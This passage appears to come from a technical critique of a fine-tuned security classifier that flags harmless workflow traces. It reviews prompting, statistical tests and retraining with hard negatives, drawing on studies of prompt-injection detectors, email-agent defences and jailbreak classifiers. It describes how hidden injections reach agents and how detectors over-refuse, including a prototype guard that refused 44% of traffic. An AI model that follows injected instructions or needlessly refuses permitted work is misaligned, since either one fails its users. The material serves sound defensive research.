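| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, trained from the model above | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner and GPT-5.4 have almost the same F1, but GPT-5.4 is far better at changing its verdict when the policy changes, a difference that F1 alone does not show.

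PolicyShiftGuard's training used matched pairs, each consisting of one image with a policy that blocks it and one that allows it. Let *s* be the model's score for "unsafe". For each pair, the training adds this penalty:

penalty = max(0, *m* − [*s*(blocking policy) − *s*(allowing policy)])

The penalty is zero only when the score under the blocking policy is at least *m* higher than the score under the allowing policy. For example, if *m* is 2 and the scores are 5 and 4.5, both probably lead to "unsafe" and the penalty is 1.5. Ordinary training rewards the correct label for each case separately, while this penalty directly rewards the model for changing its score when the policy changes.

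The team's ablations (experiments that leave out one part of a method) show that the pairs helped, but not consistently. When the team trained the 7-billion-weight model on the extra policy prompts without the penalty, its F1 was 59.2 instead of 76.9. On policies outside the training set, its score for getting both verdicts right changed as follows:

- With ordinary fine-tuning, it was 67.2.
- With policies in random order and under changing labels, it fell to 57.5.
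- With matched pairs added to the randomised training, it rose to 70.4.

Varying how the policies looked made the model worse on new policies. Adding the pairs with contrasting labels more than reversed this loss, but the final score was only about 3 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. On familiar policies, the pairs lowered the score from 83.1 to 73.8. They didn't improve the score of a smaller version, with 3 billion weights, on new policies. Contrasting labels are a plausible part of the explanation, but adding them doesn't reliably help.

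Del Rosario's model probably had little training of this kind. As far as the list of datasets shows, each workflow trace had one correct label regardless of any policy in the prompt. If so, the model could reach a low training loss without learning to apply a written policy to a trace, and the enhanced prompt required a skill it had not been trained on. Adding harmless traces, as in the proposed V5, might correct the model's bias, but it wouldn't teach the model to follow instructions any better.

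### How well current models apply a policy

Even the strongest general-purpose models make mistakes when a policy is long or complicated. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such models and five guardrails that accept custom policies on 1,000 conversations, each with a policy at three levels of difficulty. The models had to name exactly the rules that each conversation violated, and GPT-5.5 did best.

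| Level | What the policy contains | Exactly right (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rules that apply independently | 54.0% |
| 1 | Rules with exceptions and extra conditions | 35.3% |
| 2 | The same structure, rewritten with invented concepts | 12.9% |

These percentages are lower than they would be for a simple safe-or-unsafe decision, because a single mistake on any rule counts as a failure. The policies average about 20 rules. If errors on different rules were independent, GPT-5.5 would need to judge about 97% of the rules correctly to reach the first result, 95% for the second and 90% for the third.

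The drop from the first level to the second is the most relevant to false alarms. Developers often try to stop false alarms by adding exceptions, such as "uploads to our approved backup provider are allowed", which cancel violations that would otherwise count. The benchmark also includes distractor rules, which are about the same topic as the conversation but don't apply to it. These test for the kind of mistake Del Rosario's model made when it called a routine software release "privilege escalation".

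### What corrective prompts cost

Most studies of fine-tuned guardrails report F1 or a similar combined score, so they don't show whether a better prompt reduced false alarms or just replaced them with missed violations. Some studies of general-purpose models report both kinds of error, and they often find that one falls as the other rises.

*Visual Sanad* (Abtahi, Shahid and Maksud, 2026) asked models whether Qur'an quotations in images matched the verse numbers printed with them. Three quarters of the 2,400 images had a wrong number. Some images also had a decorative border or a header such as "Verified Qur'anic Citation", and some models used the headers as a shortcut. For example, InternVL3.5-38B accepted 69% of wrong citations on plain images and 89% when a header was present. The researchers then added one sentence telling the models not to treat decoration or headers as evidence.

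| Model | Wrong citations accepted, before → after | Correct citations rejected, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 81.6% → 48.1% | 10.8% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 52.2% → 43.2% | 35.7% → 46.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14.9% → 13.5% | 1.7% → 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.9% → 14.4% | 0.3% → 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.7% → 4.7% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% | 0.2% → 0.3% |

With the sentence in its prompt, InternVL gained 33 points on wrong citations (the first column of results) and lost 32 on correct ones (the second). If rejecting a citation counts as a flag, the model's *d*′ fell from about 0.34 to 0.23, so it was close to guessing both times. Its criterion moved by about 1.0, which is four times the average difference between the refusing and answering prompts in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, and about half of what Del Rosario's model would need to reach a 5% false positive rate. A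 single sentence can therefore greatly change a model's tendency to flag without making its verdicts more useful. This one did so even though it named a specific shortcut and didn't ask for stricter judgments in general.

GPT-4.1 improved slightly on both measures. GPT-5.6 Terra had the same error rates with either prompt, so the added sentence either changed none of its verdicts or corrected as many errors as it caused.

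Similar trade-offs appear in other tasks. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, found that a stronger prompt helped models catch more bad citations but also made them flag more valid ones (one model's false positive rate was 34.9%). In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, a hint from an apparent authority about the right verdict. A one-line warning was the best defence, but the hint still overturned some correct verdicts. The defences also often blocked a larger share of the cases where the hint would have corrected a mistake than of those where it would have caused one.

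A prompt can also look successful if researchers count only one kind of error. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Model* that Llama 2 7B Chat identified biased content very accurately but also called more than 90% of unbiased content biased. This resembles Del Rosario's result, but Llama 2 7B Chat is a general-purpose chatbot, so a model can strongly favor one label without being fine-tuned as a classifier.

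Codebooks, the detailed sets of definitions and rules mentioned earlier, might be expected to avoid the exchange because they explain where the boundary lies. Maggini and colleagues found that a codebook was the best kind of prompt on three of their ten datasets. On one of these, which consists of news articles labelled as extremely partisan or not, it sometimes rivalled fine-tuning:

| Model | F1 with a codebook | F1 after fine-tuning |
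|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | about 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | about 0.75 | 0.68 |

Examples were less dependable on the same articles. Llama's F1 fell from 0.75 with one example per label to 0.59 with ten. Codebooks made all the models worse at telling left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news apart, and fine-tuning did far better on that task than any prompt. Rules seem to help most when an expert can write down what distinguishes the categories.

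The study reports accuracy and F1 but not the two error rates, and omitting them can make a codebook look better than it is. Mistral scored 0.86 with a codebook on a set of Bulgarian tweets, another of the three datasets where codebooks did best. Only 3% of those tweets were harmful, so a classifier that labeled every tweet harmless would score about 0.96 on the weighted F1 that the team used for its fine-tuned models.

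## What an unchanged result can and cannot prove

Some fine-tuned classifiers respond to a better prompt, so it matters why Del Rosario's did not. If instructions have no effect on the model, the experiment is a good reason to give up on prompts. But an unchanged result can also come from a small sample, how a script parses the labels, or a prompt that never reached the model in a usable form.

### How much 15 traces can rule out

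With the enhanced prompt, the model still labelled none of the 15 harmless traces BENIGN. Its true rate on traces like these could nevertheless be above zero. If the model labels a share *p* of them BENIGN, the chance of seeing no such label in *n* independent traces is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that keeps this chance at 5% or more is the one-sided 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

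| Harmless traces tested, none labelled BENIGN | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The experiment therefore used too few traces to rule out that the prompt clears almost one harmless trace in five. Even if it does, the effect would be too small to be useful, since the company with 9,900 harmless workflows a day would still have to review about 8,100 of them.

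The claim about all prompts has weaker support, because Del Rosario tried only one new prompt. If the enhanced prompt were a random draw from the prompts that a competent developer might write, its one failure would, by the same formula, leave an upper bound of 95% on the share that would succeed. Five failures in five draws would lower the bound to 45%, and ten in ten to 26%. These figures are only a rough guide, because developers don't pick prompts at random and usually try a promising one early. Testing the same prompt on more traces would not increase the number of prompts sampled.

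### Equal totals can hide changed labels

Del Rosario reports the same totals for both prompts but not the label of each trace. Here are two ways in which the 15 harmless traces could have produced those totals:

| Label with the plain prompt → label with the enhanced prompt | If nothing changed | If ten labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| MALICIOUS → MALICIOUS | 10 | 5 |
| MALICIOUS → SUSPICIOUS | 0 | 5 |
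| SUSPICIOUS → MALICIOUS | 0 | 5 |
| SUSPICIOUS → SUSPICIOUS | 5 | 0 |

The false positive rate in both the middle and last columns is 66.7% before and after the prompt is added. The prompt has no visible effect in the middle column, while in the last column it changes two thirds of the labels, but the changes cancel out.

McNemar's test is the standard way to compare two methods on the same cases. It ignores cases that both methods treat alike and uses two counts. Let *b* be the number of false alarms that the new prompt removes and *c* the number that it creates:

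statistic = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

The strength of the evidence depends on how individual items change, not just on the totals. If a prompt makes no difference on average, each change is equally likely to go either way. Suppose a prompt cuts the false alarms from 10 to 4. If it removes six and creates none, the chance of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is about 3%. If it removes eight and creates two, the totals are the same but the chance is about 11%.

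When the totals are equal, *b* equals *c* and the statistic is zero, so the test can't detect a net effect in either column of the table, but the two counts are still informative. If no labels change, applying the bound from the previous section to the ten false alarms shows that the prompt could correct at most about 26% of such cases. If five labels change each way, the rough 95% interval for the net effect runs from a 41-point fall in the false positive rate to a 41-point rise. A second run of the plain prompt would show how many labels change by chance.

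The totals also might not show changes in how the malicious traces were classified. Del Rosario counts both SUSPICIOUS and BENIGN as misses for these traces, so every reported measure would stay the same if the six previously classified as SUSPICIOUS were now classified as BENIGN.

Del Rosario used McNemar's test to compare the original and fine-tuned models on the 70 multiple-choice questions. The test uses the number of questions that only the original model got right and the number that only the fine-tuned model got right. No pair of counts consistent with the reported gain of 22 questions gives the reported statistic of 18.05, with or without the usual small-sample correction. Publishing the two counts would let readers find the source of the discrepancy.

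### What else could explain the result

The probability of MALICIOUS may have fallen without any label changing, as in the earlier example where a prompt cut the odds twelvefold. At a temperature of 0.1, such a drop would be almost undetectable from the labels.

Another possibility is that the model never received the prompt in a form it could use. Chat models are trained with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The enhanced prompt in Del Rosario's appendix uses the markers of Meta's Llama 3.1 chat models, but TensorBlock's *fdtn-ai/Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct*, a page for a converted copy of the original model, gives a template with different markers. Such a mismatch can greatly affect a model's output. An independent developer, skyuu72, who fine-tuned the same original model in 2026, reports in *Llama-Quantara-Sentinel-8B* that early builds with a replacement template couldn't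 stop generating and wrote both sides of the conversation.

Del Rosario's model returned usable labels, so nothing that drastic happened. The Llama 3.1 markers are the right ones if Del Rosario also used them in fine-tuning, but we can't tell, because the training script in the paper omits the step that formats the examples.

The script might also have failed to apply the new instructions. Weerawardhena and colleagues built a default system prompt into the original model's template, and developers can override it. A mistake in the override could leave the default in place. A simpler bug could send the plain prompt twice, which would produce the identical totals that Del Rosario reports. The software is less likely to have cut the prompt off, because the prompt is only a few hundred words long and the training script allowed 2,048 tokens per example.

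A script can also misread the model's answers. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) scored the same models both by comparing the probabilities of the labels and by searching the generated text for a label. With minimal prompts that gave no instructions, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B classified 84.8% of film reviews correctly when scored by label probabilities, but 14.2% when scored by text search. With prompts that stated the task and the permitted labels, as Del Rosario's do, text search found the right answer 91.3% of the time, so a failure on that scale is unlikely here.

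Adding examples can make a model fail more often, even when the prompt lists the labels. In *FLARE*, Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025) asked GPT-4 Turbo to sort 900 texts about elections into six kinds of manipulation, with six attempts per text. Without examples, the model gave no usable final answer for 1.4% of the texts. With two examples per category, the failure rate rose to 52.9%, and 337 of the 476 failures were formatting errors. The team counted answers such as "Classification: Conspiracy" as failures because the extra word broke the required format. The sample replies in Del Rosario's enhanced prompt also begin with "Classification".

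Del Rosario doesn't explain how the script extracted the labels. If it searched each reply for "malicious" before "benign", it would count "BENIGN, with no malicious activity" as an alarm. The prompt's closing request to identify attack patterns makes such wording more likely. That search order could explain why neither prompt produced a single BENIGN label, but not all of the false alarms. Del Rosario quotes the threats the model claimed to find in four harmless workflows under the plain prompt, including "resource exhaustion attempt" for a routine check of disk space.

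Two examples may have been too few, and neither showed a SUSPICIOUS trace. A few examples can be enough to teach an answer format. In Pecher and colleagues' tests, adding two examples per label to the minimal prompts raised Llama's accuracy from 14.2% to 58.1% when measured by text search, but only from 84.8% to 95.1% when measured by label probability. Most of the improvement in the text scores came from clearer answers. Del Rosario's model already answered in the right format, so it had less to gain from so few examples.

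Finally, the errors may predate the fine-tuning. Del Rosario tested the original model on the multiple-choice questions but not on the 30 traces. Foundation AI's *Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct*, the original model's public page, warns that it "may not fully understand complex, multi-step security scenarios" without a clear explanation, and that it may reflect biases in security writing. If the original model flags the same harmless traces, the attack-heavy fine-tuning data can't be the whole cause. But versions built on the original model don't always flag most harmless activity. skyuu72's version raised false alarms on 27.3% of 22 harmless logs, although those logs and the training data differed from Del Rosario's.

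### The example that should have worked

With the enhanced prompt, the model labelled no harmless trace BENIGN, so it must have misclassified the emailed report that it had earlier called "data exfiltration". A lack of guidance can't easily explain this error, because the prompt's benign example has the same three actions in the same order. The model could have classified the trace correctly just by copying the example's label, which general-purpose models often do.

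The main remaining possibilities are that the model was almost completely insensitive to the prompt or that the test had a fault. Insensitivity would support Del Rosario's conclusion more strongly than a failure on difficult traces would. If the test had a fault, we could learn very little about prompting from it. Rerunning this one trace and recording the label probabilities would be a quick way to start telling the two apart.

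### The case for giving up on prompts

Del Rosario can reasonably reply that developers need a remedy that works, not a proof that no prompt could work. The enhanced prompt contained what a competent practitioner would try, and it addressed known false alarms by name. Cisco had advertised that the original model follows ordinary instructions without extra fine-tuning, so it was sensible to try prompting. If a prompt can't correct the classifier's error even on a near copy of an example in the prompt, there is little reason to deploy that prompt or spend weeks rewording it.

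This reply is stronger still because a longer prompt makes every verdict slower and more expensive, while each of Del Rosario's last two training rounds took only 30 minutes. Collecting good harmless traces would take longer, but the developer would have to do it only once for each new version.

This is a good argument for moving on from prompting after a short check for faults. It supports the claim that ordinary prompt writing is unlikely to repair this model, which is narrower than the paper's claim. It also assumes that the prompt reached the model correctly, which a competent practitioner would check first if a prompt changed nothing at all.

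### A test that could settle the question

The tester should begin by saving the exact text the model receives, including the turn markers and any default system prompt. skyuu72's test program prints a short code computed from the system prompt on every run, so an accidental change is visible immediately. skyuu72 also published all the prompts and replies, which lets others check for parsing errors.

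The next step is a positive control, a test that should succeed if the set-up works. The prompt could be "Answer BENIGN for every trace." A slightly harder version would make the label depend on the trace, for example "Answer BENIGN if the workflow generates a PDF, and MALICIOUS otherwise." If the model follows the first prompt but not the second, it can produce the label on request but has trouble applying an instruction to individual traces.

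The original model should then judge the same traces with both the plain and the enhanced prompt, using its own turn markers. Del Rosario needs to settle which model that is, because the paper's text names version 1.1 while its training script and guerilla7's public page name the version without that number. The results would help to separate what fine-tuning added from what was already there:

| False alarms from the original model | What this would imply |
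|---|---|
| Few with either prompt | Fine-tuning introduced the false alarms. |
| Many with the plain prompt, few with the enhanced one | The errors are older than the fine-tuning, but fine-tuning made the model harder to correct with a prompt. |
| Many with both prompts | Fine-tuning may not be to blame for either the errors or the null result. |

Testing the two earlier fine-tuned versions as well would show whether the resistance appeared in the main training run or in the short rounds that followed.

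For every trace and prompt, the tester should record the probability of each label at the point where the model writes it, before any reasoning. The total probability of the three labels matters too. Pecher and colleagues found that minimal prompts often gave the labels probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, which means that they were comparing answers the model would almost never write. If the total is reasonably high, the effect of a prompt on a trace is:

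shift = log-odds with the plain prompt − log-odds with the new prompt

Here the log-odds compare MALICIOUS with BENIGN. The tester should average the shifts separately for harmless and malicious traces. If both averages are 3 toward BENIGN, the prompt has only made the model more lenient. If they are 3 for harmless traces and 1 for malicious ones, the prompt has moved the two groups 2 units further apart. Distinguishing these outcomes matters especially for Del Rosario's model, whose labels gave no evidence that it could tell the groups apart.

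The number of examples should rise in steps, such as 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48, with all three labels represented and no test traces among them. If the results shift steadily, the trend would suggest how many more examples the model needs. No change across the steps would suggest that more won't help. At about 120 tokens per example, roughly 60 examples would fit within the 8,192-token limit that Del Rosario gives. The original model was trained on sequences of only 4,096 tokens, so performance might suffer before the prompt reaches that limit.

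Pecher and colleagues tried ten wordings of each kind of prompt, which would be a reasonable number here. On a multiple-choice test, the accuracy of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B had a standard deviation of 20.7 points across ten minimal prompts, but only 0.7 points across ten that stated the task and options. Wording may matter less once the task is clear. The tester should choose the best wording on one set of traces and report its results on another, because the best of ten will look better than it is on the traces used to choose it.

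Fifty-nine harmless traces are enough to show that a prompt almost never produces a BENIGN label, but showing that a prompt is good enough to deploy takes many more. The company in the earlier example needed a false positive rate of about 0.6%. An upper bound that low requires about 500 harmless traces with no false alarms. Del Rosario proposes evaluating at least 500 traces, but if half of 500 were malicious, the 250 harmless ones would give a bound of 1.2% even with no false alarms.

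Every result should include both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. If the model obeyed the prompt that dictates BENIGN, it would raise no false alarms but would miss every attack. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, argues that tests of guardrails should measure both kinds of error, as well as speed and cost. A prompt with 60 examples adds thousands of tokens to every check, which makes each check slower and more expensive.

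The main outcomes would point to different next steps:

| Outcome | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| The dictated label fails in both models | The set-up is probably faulty, and the original null result may be too. |
| The dictated label works only in the original model | Fine-tuning has made the model nearly insensitive to instructions, so prompting is a poor investment. |
| Log-odds fall equally for harmless and malicious traces | The prompt acts like a higher threshold, which is cheaper to adjust directly. |
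| Log-odds fall more for harmless traces | The prompt improves discrimination, and better wording or more examples may be enough. |
| The dictated label works, but no wording or number of examples shifts the log-odds | Del Rosario's conclusion holds for this model and for ordinary prompts. |

In the last case, the tester could still run an automated search for one prompt that works across a set of traces, then try it on new ones. If it worked there too, that would prove that text can correct the model, even if no developer would have thought of the prompt. A failed search would make Del Rosario's claim more credible, although a search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

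## Retraining with harmless examples that look suspicious

Del Rosario's first remedy is to retrain the model on equal numbers of harmless and malicious traces. Retraining changes the weights, so it isn't subject to the limits of prompting. But recent work on prompt-injection detectors suggests that equal numbers matter less than what the harmless examples look like.

### Rebalancing and hard negatives

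Hard negatives are harmless examples that a developer adds to the training set because they resemble attacks. To rebalance the set, a developer instead adds harmless examples of any kind until the two classes are about the same size.

A hypothetical training set has 900 attacks, 810 of them with many steps, and 100 harmless traces, 10 of them with many steps. The developer then adds 800 harmless traces, either with the same 10% share of many-step traces or all with many steps.

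| Training set | Many-step traces (attacks / harmless) | Chance that a many-step trace is an attack | Chance that a short trace is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 810 / 10 | 98.8% | 50% |
| With 800 more of the same mix | 810 / 90 | 90% | 10% |
| With 800 many-step harmless traces | 810 / 810 | 50% | 50% |

Adding more harmless traces in the same mix as before divides the classifier's odds that any given trace is an attack by 9, as Elkan's rule predicts. Raising the threshold would have the same effect without retraining. A harmless workflow with many steps still looks like an attack to the classifier. If the added harmless traces have many steps, the number of steps no longer predicts the label, so the classifier can no longer use it as a shortcut.

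### Harmless twins of attacked conversations

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, come close to comparing the two approaches directly. Their detectors are probes that read an AI agent's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to a slower second check. They ran six open models in AgentDojo, a simulation of banking, office, chat and travel applications in which attackers hide instructions in the files and messages the agent reads.

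Researchers usually train such probes only on attacked conversations. They label the moments just after the agent reads an injection as attacks and all other moments as harmless. Injections in AgentDojo arrive at predictable points and make the text longer, so a probe can use position and length as a shortcut. A simple classifier given only seven numbers about position and length achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.96 to 0.98 on the usual test.

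To remove the shortcut, Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of hard negative to the training data: clean twins, which show the same moment of the same task without the injection, and look-alikes, which put the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. They also added the other moments from the clean conversations and some attacks without their formatting. The table gives median results at a threshold of 0.5 on new tasks in applications included in the probes' training data.

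| Probe | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Unformatted attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Class-balanced classifier, standard data | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% |
| Same classifier, with the added examples | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |

The second row is the best evidence on rebalancing. Kale and Vishwanath gave the two classes equal total weight when they trained that classifier, and it still flagged most of the harmless cases. They used the same weighting for the third row, so the improvement must come from the new examples. The standard data had roughly three harmless moments for every attack, so an excess of attacks can't explain the original false alarms either.

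The "harmless instructions" are sentences such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. None of the probes was trained on them, so the drop from 81% to 33% shows that retraining also helped with a kind of text outside the training data. It helped less with look-alikes in other attack formats; the retrained probe still flagged 49% of those.

Each kind of hard negative mainly fixed the shortcut it targeted. In a separate comparison, adding only twins cut the share of flagged twins from 57% to 22% but left 89% of look-alikes flagged. Adding only look-alikes cut the share of flagged look-alikes from 96% to 12% but left 37% of twins flagged. Adding clean moments from other points in the conversations helped much less than adding twins, lowering the share of flagged twins only to 45%.

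Each model received fewer than 2,000 new harmless examples, compared with at least 12,000 already in the data. The new examples also helped a simple text filter based on word frequencies, reducing the share of look-alikes it flagged from 81% to 4%. Both detectors are much simpler than a fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights, which could find subtler shortcuts.

Even the improved probe would raise mostly false alarms at the default threshold. If 1% of the texts that agents read contained an attack, the probe would send 74,000 of every million texts to the second check, and at most 10,000 of those would contain an attack. The standard probe would send 315,000.

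### When a higher threshold is enough

A stricter threshold removes much of the difference between the probes. Kale and Vishwanath also set each threshold to flag 1% of normal traffic in the training applications. The retrained probe then caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% for the probe trained without the added examples. Most twins scored below the stricter threshold and most successful attacks scored above it, so a developer with access to the scores could have avoided many of the false alarms without retraining.

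In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) raised a detector's threshold until the detector flagged about 5% of NotInject, a set of 339 harmless texts that contain words typical of attacks. The detector then caught only 36.9% of the attacks in BIPIA, a public collection of injections hidden in emails, web pages and other documents. The scores of attacks and harmless texts overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them well.

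A text detector trained on two collections of attacks wrongly flagged 65.2% of the test texts from NotInject, a set of harmless texts that look suspicious. After Hashmi and colleagues added other NotInject texts to its training data as hard negatives, it flagged 0.6% of the test texts. Its F1 score on BIPIA fell slightly, from 0.770 to 0.730.

They also compared two versions of their full system, which checks whether an email asks for an action that the user didn't request. Both versions had strict thresholds, but only one had trained on NotInject texts:

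| Training data | Held-out harmless texts flagged | Mean F1 across attack benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Without NotInject texts | 6 of 113 | 0.038 |
| With NotInject texts | 0 of 113 | 0.451 |

Both versions raised few false alarms, but the version without hard negatives lost nearly all its ability to detect attacks. The count of zero false alarms was somewhat lucky, since the same configuration flagged 8 of 339 harmless texts (2.4%) over three different splits of those texts.

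Del Rosario's model looks more like the email detector than the probes, because its labels rank malicious traces above harmless ones no better than chance. If its underlying scores separate the two just as poorly, raising the threshold won't help, and the case for retraining is stronger.

### Harmless examples from a different source

The held-out texts in the email study came from the same collection as the hard negatives in training. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested what happens when the two come from different collections. They fine-tuned two small language models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, on 27,093 prompts. Of these, 53% were injections and 47% were harmless, so the classes were almost as balanced as Del Rosario wants.

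DeBERTa flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but it flagged 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts on topics such as security and system prompts, which Shire and Kim took from three public collections. It flagged 48.1% of 600 similar prompts that they wrote themselves. No threshold brought the false positive rate on the public prompts down to 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or above. In one training run, DeBERTa gave about a third of all these difficult prompts a score of at least 0.9.

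Shire and Kim then added 419 hard negatives in the style of their own prompts and retrained each model five times.

| Model | Researchers' own prompts flagged | Public prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% → 0.1% | 31.4% → 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% → 1.2% | 46.1% → 39.0% |

Retraining appeared to solve the problem on the first set, but on the public prompts DeBERTa barely changed, and DistilBERT's improvement varied too much across the five runs to be statistically clear. Using 100, 200 or 300 hard negatives instead of 419 gave similar results, so adding more of the same kind would probably not have helped.

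Shire and Kim didn't try retraining with hard negatives from the public collections, which might have worked. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18.3% of those from OpenAssistant and 4.7% of those from Dolly. The ordinary training data included paraphrased prompts from OpenAssistant and Dolly but none from LMSYS, so familiarity with a source may help. The LMSYS prompts may also be harder to classify. DeBERTa was much more likely to flag harmless prompts that assign a role or frame an instruction as fiction, and the collections may contain different shares of these.

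Including harmless examples on the right topic doesn't always remove a shortcut. As described earlier, SecAlign's false refusals mostly required both a trigger word and a security topic. Yet Li and Zhao write that its preference training had included harmless security documents, marked as safe to prevent this kind of refusal. They think the training narrowed the reaction to trigger words instead of removing it. They didn't train a version without those documents, so this explanation is untested. It is also odd that the refusals were concentrated on the topic the documents covered.

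### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Anthropic faced an extreme version of the problem when it developed classifiers to guard its Claude models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that their prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic because they had prioritized robustness to attacks. Outside testers tried to get past the prototype in a trial, but the researchers judged its refusal rate too high for practical use.

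The team generates its training data from a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. A language model writes example requests and answers for each item, and the team creates more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and wrapping them in known attacks. To reduce refusals, the team kept the forbidden content the same but greatly expanded the list of permitted content, added more kinds of variation and reset the thresholds. The refusal rate fell to about 1.74%, roughly one twenty-fifth of what it had been. A sample of earlier attacks also succeeded less often against the new version, though the attackers had designed them for the old one.

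A later constitution, about chemical weapons, permits some items that closely resemble forbidden ones. The forbidden list covers producing and purifying chemical agents and getting access to laboratories, while the permitted list includes "Scaling up production of agriculture", "Purification of natural gas" and "Accessing a college laboratory". The permitted items are used to generate hard negatives, which are harmless examples worded like forbidden requests. Sharma and colleagues call permitted categories essential for limiting refusals, and report that robustness to attacks also drops without them. But the team made several changes at once, so we can't separate the effect of the harmless examples on the 25-fold reduction from that of the thresholds.

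With the chemical-weapons constitution, the classifiers added about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. The guarded model blocked 95% of a varied set of attacks, compared with 14% for the unguarded model, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running it. The team also prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do the same job, using instructions alone, step-by-step reasoning, or 32 examples. The fine-tuned classifiers used a smaller model but caught more attacks and added fewer refusals than any of these, and they cost less. This supports Del Rosario's preference for training, but the comparison used a prompted general-purpose model and did not test a better prompt on a biased classifier.

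Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare the older design with three successors:

| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
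| Cheap classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The paper compares the last system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but a fairer comparison in the table shows that refusals fell by about a third. The vulnerability rates are based on small counts (13, 2, 5 and 1). These gains came mostly from giving the classifier more context and from running the most compute-intensive part less often. Cunningham and colleagues leave teaching the intended boundary with targeted synthetic examples to future work.

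An attack detector for workflows probably won't have refusal rates this low, because ordinary workflows are full of uploads, credentials and administrator commands, while few ordinary conversations with Claude come anywhere near chemical or biological weapons. Sharma's team also found that false alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

### What retraining costs

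The first difficulty is getting labelled data. A company with 10,000 workflows a day could collect 80,000 traces in eight days and label them all harmless. If 1% of its workflows are malicious, about 800 of the labels would be wrong, and most of the correct ones would be on easy cases. Checking every trace by hand, at one minute each, would take over 1,300 hours.

Hard negatives take more effort per example because they lie close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. Sharma and colleagues warn that supposedly harmless examples from automated attack generation can come so close to it that their labels become unreliable. Careful people can often still agree, as in the PIDS-Bench study, where two annotators agreed on whether a prompt was harmless in 199 of 200 cases. Workflow traces are probably harder to label, since the right answer can depend on a company's own rules.

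Retraining can also lower the true positive rate. When Kale and Vishwanath tested their probes on applications absent from training, the added examples cut the share of clean twins flagged from 70% to 6%, but also cut the share of unformatted attacks flagged from 95% to 58%. The retrained probe ranked these attacks above their clean twins more reliably than the standard probe did, so a lower threshold could recover some of the loss. In PIDS-Bench, hard negatives slightly lowered F1 in specialised fields such as law and medicine, from 0.960 to 0.947 for DeBERTa.

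Hashmi and colleagues found that, with strict thresholds, the trained system that performed best on average caught only 2.3% of 1,272 attacks in a collection from NVIDIA. GPT-4.1 mini, with a prompt and no extra training, caught 75.2% of them while flagging 1.5% of the NotInject texts. The trained system did better on BIPIA, with an F1 of 0.73 against 0.63 for GPT-4.1 mini. A developer considering retraining should therefore also test a general-purpose model without extra training, which may be better at separating some kinds of attack from harmless text.

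Forgetting is harder to assess, because none of these studies measured what a classifier that outputs labels lost. The closest evidence is from Li and Zhao, who tested assistants on 97 AgentDojo tasks. Llama 3 completed 86.6% of the tasks before SecAlign training and 63.9% after it, and Mistral fell from 50.5% to 1.0%. Many of the failures came at the first step, before the assistant had read any outside text. Meta's own SecAlign model, built on Llama 3.1, completed 85.6%, so such damage is avoidable. A model that only labels traces doesn't need to use tools. But Del Rosario also wants the model to answer security questions, and a classifier that loses the ability to follow instructions can't adapt to a new policy through its prompt.

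Policy changes can require another round of retraining. If a company approves a new storage provider, training examples that treat uploads to it as theft become wrong. A developer who uses a constitution can edit its list and generate new data without collecting examples by hand, but must still retrain the classifier, reset its thresholds and test it again. Classifiers trained to apply changeable policies avoid some of this work.

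### Del Rosario's 160,000 traces

Del Rosario's planned dataset of 80,000 benign and 80,000 malicious traces would probably make the model use the label BENIGN more often, but it is less certain to make the model more accurate. The looser of Del Rosario's two sets of targets requires a *d*′ of at least 0.67, and the stricter set requires about 2.0. The current labels give −0.17. Balancing the two classes alone would hardly change *d*′, so the new traces would have to teach the model a distinction it doesn't currently make.

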